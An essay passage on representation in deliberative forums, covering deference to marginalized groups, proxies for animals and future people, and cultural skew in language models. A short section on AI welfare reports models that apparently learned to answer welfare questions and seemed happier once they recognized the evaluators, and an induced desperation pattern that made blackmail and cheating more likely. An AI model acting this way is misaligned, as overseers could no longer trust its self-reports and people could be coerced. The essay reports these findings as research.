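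Reserved seats also require someone to decide which groups get them. Mansbridge prefers flexible arrangements to permanent quotas partly for this reason, though in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (2023) she is more favourable to some gender quotas outside the United States. She also writes that she had not stressed enough how far embedded racism and sexism limit what descriptive representatives can do. A reserved seat gives someone a chance to speak, but she may still lack allies, credibility or a shared vocabulary.

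### What about everyone who was not selected?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving citizens' assemblies the power to make binding decisions. Members chosen by lottery may resemble the public at first, but they then study the subject and change their minds, while most of the public does neither. If the Japanese poll that turned participants against individually invested pensions had been binding, many citizens would have had to accept a policy they disagreed with, without knowing whether studying the subject would have changed their minds too. Lafont calls this blind deference, by which she chiefly means submitting to the judgment of people one has no control over. Lafont (2020), *A militant defence of democracy*, describes government by lottery as "rule of the minority" and argues that decisions should answer to the public's own considered opinion.

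Goodin (2020) replies in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that deference isn't blind if people use their own judgment to decide whom to trust, as a patient does when she follows her doctor's advice. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, many participants in a deliberative poll came to prefer a president chosen by two-thirds of Parliament to one elected by the voters. They reasoned that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a popular election was more likely to produce a party politician. Someone watching a television report of the poll could ask whether that reason mattered to her too, and update her opinion accordingly. Goodin adds that nobody should demand deference from people who find such reasoning unpersuasive.

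His reply works well for assemblies that advise, and *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* points out that the vast majority have had this role. It is less convincing for a final decision about humanity's future. The housekeeper could read the assembly's reasons and judge them for herself. If no one in the assembly had lived as she does, she might see at once what they had overlooked. Goodin accepts that democracy requires both independent judgment and some capacity to control those who rule. If the decision were final, the housekeeper could still recognize the mistake, but she would have no such control because she could not get anyone to reopen the question.

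## Who speaks for a marginalized group once others defer to it?

A forum that includes a housekeeper still has to decide how to treat her opinion. It could defer to her, which means accepting her view or giving her the floor because of who she is. Deference seems to follow from the idea that people in her position notice wrongs that others miss. But housekeepers disagree with one another, and the one in the forum may be unusual.

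*Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (Blog of the APA, 2024) quotes an advocate for autistic people who says that anyone acting on behalf of a population must "defer to the leadership of the people who are directly affected". The advocate then asks only that nobody set policy for a community without consulting it. This is a much weaker demand, because a committee can consult autistic people and still reject their advice.

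Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, defend the stronger demand. In one example, a non-binary person says that marking gender-neutral toilets with pictures of mermaids or aliens is harmful, even if the organizers meant well. Pearlman and Williams think others should normally accept this even without being given reasons, because the speaker knows more about the experience. They also distinguish believing testimony from acting on it. An organizer who isn't convinced could still take the signs down, which takes little effort and is easy to undo. A forum making irreversible decisions can rely less on trust.

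### Táíwò on who gets into the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), an essay for the magazine The Philosopher, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist. She offered him a story she had been planning, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor and hadn't grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

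His argument against deference as a general rule runs roughly as follows.

1. Schools, employers, immigration rules and prisons filter who reaches the rooms where people make influential decisions.
2. The people an injustice harms most are the least likely to get through.
3. Members of a marginalized group who do reach the room therefore tend to differ from the rest of the group, often in the respects that matter to the discussion.
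4. A rule of deferring to people because of their identity gives these members authority to speak for everyone else in the group.
5. The rule therefore tends to serve the group's better-placed members, while the people outside remain unheard.

Táíwò's family illustrates the filtering. A 1965 law opened the United States to more immigrants from outside Europe but favoured skilled workers, such as his parents. He compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian Americans with advanced degrees to the 82 million Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day. An American committee looking for a Nigerian perspective will almost certainly hear from someone like him.

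Táíwò calls the result elite capture, the control of a group's benefits or voice by its better-placed members. The term comes from development studies, where it described local elites who took over aid meant for the poor. If a donor pays for a village well, for example, the landowners on the village committee may put it beside their own fields. He applies the idea to attention and political agendas. Elite capture doesn't require bad faith, and he thinks Helen's motives were good.

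Táíwò accepts that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else present, and that her interests may match those of her group, but he argues that nobody should assume either. His argument doesn't show that deferring to people is worse than ignoring them. A group's elite and its other members will disagree more on some questions than on others, and he doesn't try to measure how much.

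He also doubts that suffering usually teaches people much. He accepts that it can when people work through it together, as in consciousness-raising, but thinks it probably damages them more often. Deference then makes traumatized people responsible for supplying political insight that everyone should be working to find, and it gives everyone else an excuse not to do that work.

### Building a different room

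Táíwò instead proposes building institutions with the people affected, and his example is Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River. Within a month residents were complaining that the water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty scientists, insisted that the water was safe, and later left two contaminated samples out of a report on lead. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the residents, so having a member of their group in power didn't protect them.

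Residents recruited outside scientists with laboratories and gave their neighbours kits for collecting samples. Together they proved the official report wrong. Years of further campaigning led to the replacement of lead pipes and a settlement of about $600 million. Táíwò stresses that this was only a partial victory, since money couldn't undo the poisoning.

Besides testifying, the residents of Flint decided what to investigate and helped collect the evidence, which made them inquirers in Medina's sense. A worldwide forum could also pay housekeepers to run their own study of life on call, with help from researchers they chose. But no test will settle whether a household may buy someone's permanent availability, the way a laboratory could settle whether Flint's water contained lead. New institutions also filter out some people, such as those without the free time to join.

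### Including people without deferring to them

Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, argue that standpoint theory calls for inclusion, and that people who take it to require deference have misunderstood it. They distinguish two reasons for deferring. Someone may defer to climate scientists because she lacks the time to study the climate herself, though she could in principle. Or she may defer because she believes she could never learn the truth herself. Tilton and Toole think demands for deference to marginalized people usually rest on this belief. They reject it because they hold that anyone can achieve a standpoint with enough work.

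Tilton and Toole also think that habitual deference makes people worse at inquiry. An organizer who takes down the mermaid signs without understanding the complaint can't explain it to anyone else, and probably won't recognize the same attitude when it appears in another form. They would have her give the complaint "special weight" instead, which means taking it more seriously than she otherwise would and finding out what supports it, particularly if it surprises her. The same applies when a marginalized person disputes a progressive view. That person may be mistaken, but dismissing them out of hand would protect the view from fair criticism.

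Tilton and Toole's argument is partly a proposal for how standpoint theory should develop, since they acknowledge that some of its defenders do ask for deference. It also leaves a good deal of deference in place. Nobody in a worldwide inquiry could personally investigate every complaint, so most participants would have to take most reports on trust, much as they do with climate science. The forum can still insist that some of its members understand each complaint before the forum as a whole reaches a conclusion.

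The blog essay *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* uses standpoint theory as a guide to where people should look for evidence. Social position is only a rough guide, so once an inquirer learns more about people's experiences, motives and contacts, she should rely mainly on that. If two people belong to the same racial minority and only one has suffered discrimination, she should prefer that person as a source. By this rule, Helen had reason to ask Táíwò only until she learned how he had grown up. But the essay covers only the gathering of evidence, and a forum also has to decide when it has heard enough and what to conclude.

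### A majority vote or an achieved standpoint

In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright defends deference to a marginalized group as a whole. He takes the group's standpoint on a question to be the view that would get the most votes if all the marginalized people affected by the question voted. This avoids Táíwò's objection in principle, because people outside the room have the same vote as those inside.

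Bright supports the proposal with the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority vote of a large group is very likely to be right. When each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. If a widespread ideology instead lowers each voter's chance to 45%, a majority of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time. Bright argues that the theorem's two conditions often hold in real cases of oppression.

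Bright wants to drop the achievement thesis, the claim that people have to work to reach a standpoint. Someone has to judge who has done that work, and he suspects that the test is often whether a person agrees with academics in the humanities. A leader could then claim to speak for the marginalized without finding out what most of them think. Bright's model is W. E. B. Du Bois, who mocked "car-window" sociologists for thinking they could understand the American South from a holiday trip.

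Kai Milanovich replied in 2025 that this removes what made standpoint theory critical. In an example Milanovich takes from Toole, Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, tells her college exactly where its building is inaccessible. She knows this from getting around the building every day, which gives her an advantage over other students but not yet a standpoint. To achieve one, she would have to work out with others how her surroundings have affected what she knows and expects, which she couldn't learn from a count of opinions. She might conclude that her shame about her body comes from other people's standards, or find that she and many transgender students both need safe, accessible toilets.

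Milanovich adds that a majority may hold prejudices against its own members or against another marginalized group, and that a leader bound by the majority would have no basis for challenging those prejudices. Milanovich answers the charge of elitism by saying that a standpoint is always open to revision, and that an analysis that doesn't fit the group's experience has failed. That is a good standard, but someone still has to apply it, and Milanovich admits that powerful people could abuse the process. A survey of the group would be a useful check. If activists claim a standpoint that most of the group rejects, they should explain why the majority is wrong, and the majority should have a chance to respond.

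### One group with three views

Suppose a country has 1,000 domestic workers, and a forum asks what the law should do about employers who keep them permanently on call.

- 620 workers want employers to pay for every hour on call.
- 280 want a ban, including all 20 of the group's activists.
- 100 want the right to change employers without losing their visas. They include the 60 most disadvantaged workers, migrants who live with their employers and fear that a ban would leave them without work or a home.

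Each activist has a one-in-two chance of reaching the forum, each of the 60 has a one-in-1,000 chance, and everyone else has a one-in-100 chance. The average number of domestic workers present is then

20 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.001 + 920 × 0.01 ≈ 19.3.

About 12.6 of them (65%) want a ban, compared with 28% of the whole group. The forum would have to meet about 17 times before it could expect to see one of the 60.

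| Account | Whom the forum would hear | What it would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Simple deference | The 19 or so workers present, about half of them activists | Accept a ban |
| Táíwò | The whole group, with a special effort to organize alongside the 60 | Let workers help set the question and gather evidence |
| Tilton and Toole | People with all three views, giving special weight to what each has experienced | Examine their reasons |
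| *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* | Whoever has relevant experience, such as the 60 on visas | Gather evidence, with no rule for deciding |
| Bright | All 1,000, with one vote each | Accept payment for every hour |
| Milanovich | Workers who have examined together why their views differ | Test that analysis against the whole group's experience |

Some of these accounts are compatible, since a forum could seek out the 60 first and hold a vote later. The conflict becomes serious if the majority hears about the visas and still cares only about pay. Bright could answer that visa rules are a separate question, on which only the migrants should vote. But then whoever divides the issue into questions has much influence over which majority counts.

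The forum's question also implies a conflict that may not exist. A law could require payment for every hour and let migrants change employers, and many of the 620 might support both. The forum will see this only if someone tells it about the visas.

### Speaking for people who are absent

The 60 can't attend, so anyone who raises their problem will be speaking for them. *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, an early 1990s essay by the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff, opens with contrasting cases. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote first-person stories about Native Canadian women. At a 1988 Montreal book fair, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over", and she agreed. A year later, after Manuel Noriega overturned an election in Panama, President Bush announced that the Panamanian people had spoken and went on to plan an invasion.

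Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because that can amount to abandoning others, and because whatever a person says about her own life also affects how listeners see people like her. She proposes that speakers question their urge to speak, consider how their position affects what their words will mean, stay accountable to the people concerned, and look at the effects of their speech. By the last test, it mattered that Native writers were ready to take the space Cameron gave up, whereas nobody would take the activists' place if they fell silent about the 60.

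People can't easily hold a representative accountable if they don't know they have one. Townsend and Lupin note that a person can become a group's representative by taking on the role without anyone objecting. Others are treated as spokespeople although neither they nor the group see them that way, much as Helen treated Táíwò. The 60 could at least object if they heard about it later, unlike animals and people not yet born.

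Allies from outside the group face the same difficulty. *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (Larson 2026) discusses a proposal by Holly Lawford-Smith and William Tuckwell that an ally should act only with a group's authorization, which one or more members can give by telling her to act. An ally of the domestic workers could get that authorization for any of the three policies. Larson would instead require her to talk with and listen to some members, so that both sides learn. This is better than taking orders, but she still has to choose which members to talk to.

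### The work of explaining

Listening to marginalized people creates work for those who have to explain themselves. *Epistemic Exploitation* (Berenstain, 2016) describes how privileged people compel marginalized people to educate them about oppression. This work is usually unpaid and often painful, and it takes time that marginalized people could spend on their own projects. Berenstain thinks this burden remains even if the listener learns something and becomes an ally.

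In one of Berenstain's examples, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her to stop. Amina's white companion, Ben, asks why she was so rude. Amina is tired and doesn't want to explain the history behind her reaction, but if she refuses, Ben may see her as an angry Black woman. Berenstain doesn't object to people freely choosing to teach, but Amina's explanation would be coerced because of what she risks by refusing.

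Tilton and Toole object that deference leaves marginalized people to do everyone's thinking. But their alternative, in which listeners probe for evidence and ask critical questions, can also create more work for the person answering. Pearlman and Williams's rule would at least let that person stop after stating the complaint. A forum could reduce the burden by paying the people who answer, keeping a record of what they have already explained, and expecting participants to study it before asking for more.

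The burden of speaking for a group is heaviest when the group is small. If 1,000 people, ten of them housekeepers, split into 100 discussion groups, each housekeeper would have to visit ten groups for everyone to hear from one in person. Members of a large majority would rarely have to visit another group, because nearly every group would already include some of them.

Paying the housekeepers wouldn't make their participation fully voluntary. Blas Radi, writing for Philosophie InDebate, extends Berenstain's idea to what he calls "epistemic extortion", in which institutions ask marginalized groups to help with projects that will affect them and will go ahead whether or not they help. A worldwide inquiry with a binding result would put every small group in that position. A housekeeper could decline to explain her life to another committee, but she would still be bound by the inquiry's result.

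## How can beings who cannot testify be represented?

The housekeeper can refuse to explain her life to a committee, or tell the committee when it misunderstands her. A hen, a newborn baby or someone who will be born in 2300 can do neither. Standpoint theory relies on people who reflect on their experience, compare it with other people's and report what they find. It has no obvious place for beings who can't do these things, even though a worldwide inquiry would decide a great deal about them.

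Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims argued, protested and went on strike. But many of the remaining moral questions concern beings who can't do that. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. Engineers may learn to design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it. And people who never come to exist can't complain that nobody created them. So the process that produced past progress may not work for these questions.

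If change requires resistance from the oppressed, as Anderson holds, the prospects for beings who can't resist look worse, although animals have gained some legal protection without it. According to the RSPCA's *Animal Futures*, the charity has influenced more than 400 laws since it was founded in Britain in 1824. But factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, was killing over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Advocates for beings who can't resist seem to win less where an industry depends on the practice they oppose.

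### What evidence each of them leaves

An animal has a point of view now, and its behaviour expresses preferences. A baby's behaviour does too, and most babies will later be able to speak, though not about their first week of life. Some people with profound cognitive disabilities never use language, but they often have relatives and carers who have spent decades watching how they respond to things. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha doesn't speak, has objected to colleagues who compare people like Sesha with animals while knowing very little about such people. Both groups have difficulty testifying in words, but that doesn't settle what anyone owes them.

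A person who will be born in 2300 has no point of view yet and no behaviour to observe, so any claim about what future people want is a prediction. Who comes to exist will also depend partly on what people decide now.

Digital minds can speak, and a chatbot will talk about its feelings for as long as someone asks. But it learned to talk from human writing, and its developer then trained it to answer in particular ways, so its answers may be weak evidence that it feels anything.

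### Trustees, commissioners and reserved seats

A trustee has a legal duty to act in someone else's interests, and a court can usually step in if she doesn't. Some governments have adapted the idea for future people. In *Future design*, a review of a decade of research, Saijo (2025) mentions that Wales has a Commissioner for Future Generations. The commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but can't block a decision. Future people also can't vote to keep such offices. Israel's parliament appointed a similar commissioner in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations, then reduced the post to a deputy's a few years later.

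An advocate with a seat in the forum itself could do more. She could put questions on the agenda and object when a summary leaves something out. But organizers would have to decide how many seats to give each kind of being, and counting heads leads to strange results. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel estimates that there are about 10¹⁹ insects, and supposes that many of them can feel at least a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a person. If all of them can, their combined capacity equals that of

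10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ people,

more than a thousand times the human population. If an assembly of 100 shared out its seats on this basis, humanity would get about a twelfth of one seat. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether people should accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

Organizers could avoid this by letting the advocates speak but not vote, since a good argument doesn't need many people to make it. Interest groups would also have less reason to try to capture the seats. If the hens' advocate had a vote, egg producers and animal rights groups would both want to appoint her, and the hens couldn't say which group had the better claim to do so.

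### Reading behaviour as testimony

In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens whose preferences matter in politics. They borrow the idea of "dependent agency" from work on disability: someone may have her own preferences but be able to act on them only with help from people who know her well enough to interpret her signals. Similarly, a United Nations committee on disability rights held in 2014 that when nobody can establish what a person wants, decisions should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than what others think is good for her.

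Scientists can check such interpretations, for example by giving animals a choice. In 1965 a British government committee, trying to improve hens' welfare, advised against fine hexagonal wire as a floor for their cages. In 1973 Barry Hughes and A. J. Black let hens choose, and the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh that the committee had recommended.

Other tests measure how much an animal wants something. Georgia Mason and her colleagues put weights on the doors between a mink's cage and extras such as toys, a second nest and a pool. The mink pushed hardest to reach the pool. When the researchers blocked access to it, the mink's levels of a stress hormone rose about as much as when they went without food.

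Choices can mislead, however. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins found in the 1970s that hens from battery cages at first tended to choose a battery cage over an outdoor run, and came to prefer the run only after some experience of it. The test is whether a preference lasts once the animal knows the alternative, and the same test applies to the housekeeper who says she doesn't mind being on call. Animals also can't weigh distant consequences, so a cat's struggle at the vet's is poor evidence about whether it should be vaccinated.

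The larger limitation is that somebody else picks the options. This makes a hen, in Medina's terms, an informant but never an inquirer. She can show which of two floors she prefers, but she can't propose a dust bath that nobody has thought of or ask why she is in a cage.

People also have to be willing to accept what behaviour shows. In the interview *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter*, the philosopher recalls that in the 1980s surgeons in Britain and America still commonly operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic. The babies' distress was visible. After public outcry and campaigns, scientists looked for evidence and found that the practice was indefensible, and doctors changed it. Other people had stopped discounting signs that the babies were already giving, much as a listener might correct for prejudice against a speaker.

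### Playing the part of future people

Future people leave no such signs, so some researchers ask present people to play them. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have developed this method, called Future Design, in Japan since the early 2010s. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reported the first experiment.

In one experiment, students formed chains of three-person groups, with each group standing for a generation. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and decide how to share it. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Whenever a group chose A, both sums fell by 900 yen for the next group. If the first five groups all chose A, they would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in all. If they all chose B, they would get 13,500.

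In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate on behalf of the groups that came after. These groups chose B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) in the other chains. About 54% of the other two members ended up supporting B, compared with 28% of individuals in groups without a representative. The representatives, who shared in whatever their group took, were less reliable than these results suggest, since 10 of the 33 whose final opinions were clear supported A.

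The effect came from groups in which at least one member had scored as selfish or competitive on a questionnaire. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose B, compared with none of the nine without one. Groups whose members had all scored as cooperative chose B at similar rates with or without a representative.

Kamijo and colleagues caution that Japanese students may have tried to please the professors running the experiment. Each group could also see its predecessors' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions weren't independent, and there were only twelve chains. A more important limitation for moral inquiry is that everyone in the room knew the later groups would want more money. The experiment shows that a representative can make people give more weight to an interest they already understand, but it doesn't test whether she can discover an interest they don't yet understand.

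Results elsewhere are mixed. Saijo reports that in Dhaka, Bangladesh, groups chose the sustainable option about 30% of the time whether or not they had a representative. The rate rose above 80% when the researchers had all three members first imagine being the next generation and decide what it would ask of them, then choose again as themselves. Laboratory tests of Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes to cast for their children, have not shown a benefit.

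Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, tried the method on a real policy question in Taiwan. They asked about half of 950 survey respondents to imagine travelling to 2050 in a time machine and write down what they found there. These respondents then "returned" as representatives of future generations. They were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a carbon tax over no tax. Some of that difference may come from the instructions, which also reminded them just before they chose that present emissions affect the future climate. Kuo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a similar exercise didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

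The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used role-play for open-ended planning, which is closer to what a worldwide inquiry would need. In 2015 some residents discussed the year 2060 as themselves, while others put on festival coats and spoke as people living in 2060. The first group mostly raised present worries, such as a shortage of nursing homes. The second had more original ideas, including a nature park on a local mountain in honour of Kenji Miyazawa, an author who had climbed it. In a later session on the water supply, residents proposed raising their own water rates, and the town did so. The higher rates are good evidence that the method can make people more patient. The park, however, reflects which author people admired in 2015, and nobody knows whether anyone will read him in 2060.

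### A citizens' assembly on animals

In 2025 the RSPCA convened 44 people from England and Wales to discuss the future of animal welfare. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, they met six times for about 25 hours in total and heard from 18 experts. The group made 15 recommendations, each backed by at least 75% of its members. These included higher welfare standards on farms, support for alternative proteins and a ban on shooting animals for sport.

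Nobody in the assembly had the job of speaking for animals. Members did some exercises in imagining an animal's perspective, but these were a minor part of the programme. The evaluation assessed whether members had felt heard, informed and respected, not how well they had represented animals. The agenda also came from the public, who submitted about 250 ideas, and the organizers used polling to pick the most popular. This is a sensible way to find out what people care about, but it could exclude a question that matters a great deal to hens and that few people like to think about. None of the fifteen recommendations was to end animal farming. An advocate for animals might have made the assembly debate the idea, even if members had then rejected it.

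The RSPCA's list of assembly recommendations includes a sixteenth, on using technology to monitor animals, that the members didn't put forward. The charity disclosed this in a note, but the addition shows how easily a sponsor's view can end up among a panel's conclusions, and the animals could not object to it.

Birch proposes a more elaborate arrangement for beings that might be able to feel. Experts would report the evidence, and a panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot would decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on his book *The Edge of Sentience*, objects that the scientific evidence already involves value judgments. For example, how much evidence a scientist wants before she calls crabs sentient may depend on how bad she thinks it would be to boil a sentient crab. The panel can't discuss that judgment unless she makes it explicit.

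### When the being can talk

The AI company Anthropic publishes welfare assessments of its models. Its report on Claude Mythos Preview describes an assessment that combined automated interviews about the model's circumstances with "emotion probes", which look for internal patterns associated with emotions. Another model, Claude Opus 5, described its circumstances in mildly positive terms. Its most frequent concern was whether anyone could rely on its reports about itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model called those reports unreliable 97% of the time.

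A model that says it is content could be content, could have no experiences at all, or could be unhappy but trained to sound content. The Digital Minds Newsletter, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports Mowshowitz's suspicion that an earlier model had learned how to answer welfare questions. He also pointed out that two other models appeared markedly happier on the probes once they recognized that the welfare team was asking. The housekeeper may also act cheerful for her employers, but she had wishes before she met them, whereas a developer can shape what a model wants as well as what it says.

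Researchers can still treat a model's speech as behaviour and test whether its answers stay the same when its training or the apparent questioner changes, and whether those answers match its internal states. The newsletter describes work on another model in which inducing a pattern for desperation made blackmail and cheating more likely. Such patterns therefore influence what the model does, but this finding does not show whether the model feels desperation. The philosopher David Chalmers concludes that no available test can settle whether an AI system is conscious. Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind recommend continuing public deliberation on how to treat AI systems, hoping that people can agree on this even while they disagree about consciousness. The deliberators in their proposal are people, so it does not settle who would speak for the AI systems.

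### Proxies who hear themselves

The obvious objection to all these methods is that a person who speaks for a silent being may project her own opinions onto it while believing that she is only reporting its views.

People trying to help someone communicate can unknowingly substitute their own words entirely. In the early 1990s, many carers in the United States believed that autistic people who didn't speak could type long messages if a helper steadied their hand. Researchers tested this in 1993 by showing the typist one picture and the helper another. None of the typists named a picture that the helper hadn't seen, and some named the picture that only the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages without knowing it. Many of them were devoted to the people they worked with, so affection and daily contact did not protect them from the mistake.

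Proxies can also misjudge how good a life is. In a French survey published in 2011, 65 people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed but conscious, rated their own well-being, and 47 said they were happy. Those who replied may have been doing better than those who didn't. Even so, healthy people imagining themselves in that condition would be unlikely to guess that so many could be happy.

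People can project their own views onto future generations, who cannot contradict them. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, that used a version of Kamijo and colleagues' game. Participants chose more sustainably when they thought future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when they thought outsiders would. In the second study, the groups were Japanese and Chinese. If people care most about descendants who resemble them, someone playing a person from 2300 may well be speaking for a future version of her own country.

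Proxies can be useful despite this objection. Some interests, such as clean water or the absence of pain, are safe to attribute to almost anyone, and the problem is often that people ignore them rather than misunderstand them. Kamijo and colleagues' representatives helped with that problem. Projection does more damage when people ask which lives are worth creating or which values ought to last, the questions the long reflection is meant to answer.

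### Who corrects the proxy

When a human spokesperson misrepresents her group, its members can object. In December 2007 a New York University centre put up posters about childhood disorders written as ransom notes, as though autism had kidnapped a child. Autistic activists protested that the posters demeaned the people they were meant to help, and the centre withdrew them within weeks. The creators learned of their mistake because some of the people they had described could write to object.

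Those activists can't fully solve the problem for people who don't communicate at all. Some parents of profoundly autistic adults complain that articulate activists now speak for their children without knowing what their children's lives are like. The activists reply that parents have interests of their own. Táíwò's point about who gets into the room applies here too, but the people outside can't confirm either account. Both sides can at least make claims that others can check, such as that a man is calmer when he lives with fewer people. If he moves in with fewer people and becomes more agitated, that counts against the claim.

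Nobody can run such a check for people centuries away. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* describes how earlier generations decide alone, while later ones can neither take part nor hold them to account. The closest substitute so far is a written record. In a field experiment in Nepal that Saijo describes, 64% of participants chose the sustainable option in the ordinary version of the game, compared with 85% when participants had to leave their reasons for later generations to read. The prospect of criticism made people more considerate, but it can't correct a mistaken idea of what later generations will want.

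### How far standpoint theory extends

Parts of standpoint theory apply to beings who can't testify. The situated knowledge thesis fits animals well, since a hen's position gives her experience that a farmer lacks. The inversion thesis fits less well, because a hen may know better than anyone which floor hurts but knows nothing of the egg market or the law that keep her on it. The achievement thesis doesn't fit at all, because neither hens nor babies can do the work it requires.

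Toole accepts that people can achieve a standpoint on an oppression they don't suffer, so humans might achieve one on behalf of animals. Farm and slaughterhouse workers are well placed to start. They see what happens to the animals every day, and many of them are poor migrants whom a forum would tend to overlook. But they also have jobs to protect, and people who spend all day among suffering animals may learn not to notice the suffering. Their testimony about the animals deserves a hearing, although it can't replace the animals' own reactions.

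Future people have no such witnesses, and replacing one forum with many wouldn't produce any, because every forum would consist of people alive at the time. A longer inquiry would help future people more than it would help the other silent groups. An inquiry that lasted ten thousand years would span some 400 generations, so nearly everyone who took part would be someone not yet born today. They could speak for themselves if earlier participants had left the questions open. People born after the final decision would never get that chance, and neither would people whom the decision prevented from existing.

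## Whose concepts do language models lack?

Someone who speaks for hens or future generations may voice her own opinions instead of theirs. A worldwide inquiry would probably also rely on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to supply arguments, as MacAskill proposes, and to translate between participants. A language model learns to write by predicting how existing text continues. If live-in housekeepers wrote hardly any of that text, their ideas may be missing from what the model produces, whoever uses it.

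### Where the skew comes from

Much of the training text comes from the internet, where English dominates. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in images. ImageNet, a widely used image database, took 45% of its images from the United States and 2.2% from China and India, where about a third of humanity lives. Adding text in more languages would only partly correct the imbalance, because the people who write online aren't typical speakers of their language, and a housekeeper with no free evenings publishes very little in any language.

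Developers then pay people to rate a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, warn that some cultural misunderstandings get past both raters and safety checks. Mollema points out that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries. The benefit is limited because a rater in Kenya, for example, still has to apply criteria that somebody at the company wrote.

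A company's rules also determine what its model will discuss. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found that Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are under every wording tested. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused survey questions most often in Arabic. Safety training probably explains these refusals, though neither study traced the cause.

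Models also tend to give the most typical answer. Suppose 90% of the relevant passages give one explanation and 10% give another. A model that copied these proportions would give the rarer explanation one time in ten, and a model that always chose the most likely one would never give it. Developers can set a model between these extremes. In a simplified version of one common setting, the model squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1 and the rarer explanation appears about 1.2% of the time. A minority view can therefore almost disappear from the answers even if the training text represented it in proportion.

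### Comparing models with surveys

Researchers measure the skew by asking a model survey questions and comparing its answers with people's. Most use the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask samples of people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust.

The best-known early results date from 2023 and 2024. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions leaned towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers still differed from people's even when it was asked to answer for a particular country. Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. In their test of thinking styles, ChatGPT, given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", paired the two foods, as people in those countries tend to do. People elsewhere more often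 pair the bread with the oven that bakes it. Tao and colleagues found that the values expressed by five GPT models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the later versions Tao's group tested, naming a country brought answers closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries but didn't remove the Western default.

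More recent models do better when the question names a country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) put ten of the survey's indicators to four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) and compared their answers with those of people in 40 countries. They plotted the answers on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation. On this map the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

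When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from each country's real position. Guessing the centre of the map for every country would have been more accurate. Naming the country cut the error by roughly two-thirds, to between 0.15 and 0.24. The remaining error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia, and these included Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so a shortage of online text probably isn't the whole explanation.

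The models were worse at following change. On average, the survey round that best matched a model's answer was between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the typical model captured only about half to two-thirds of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases. An inquiry that relied on such models would tend to underestimate how far people had recently changed their minds.

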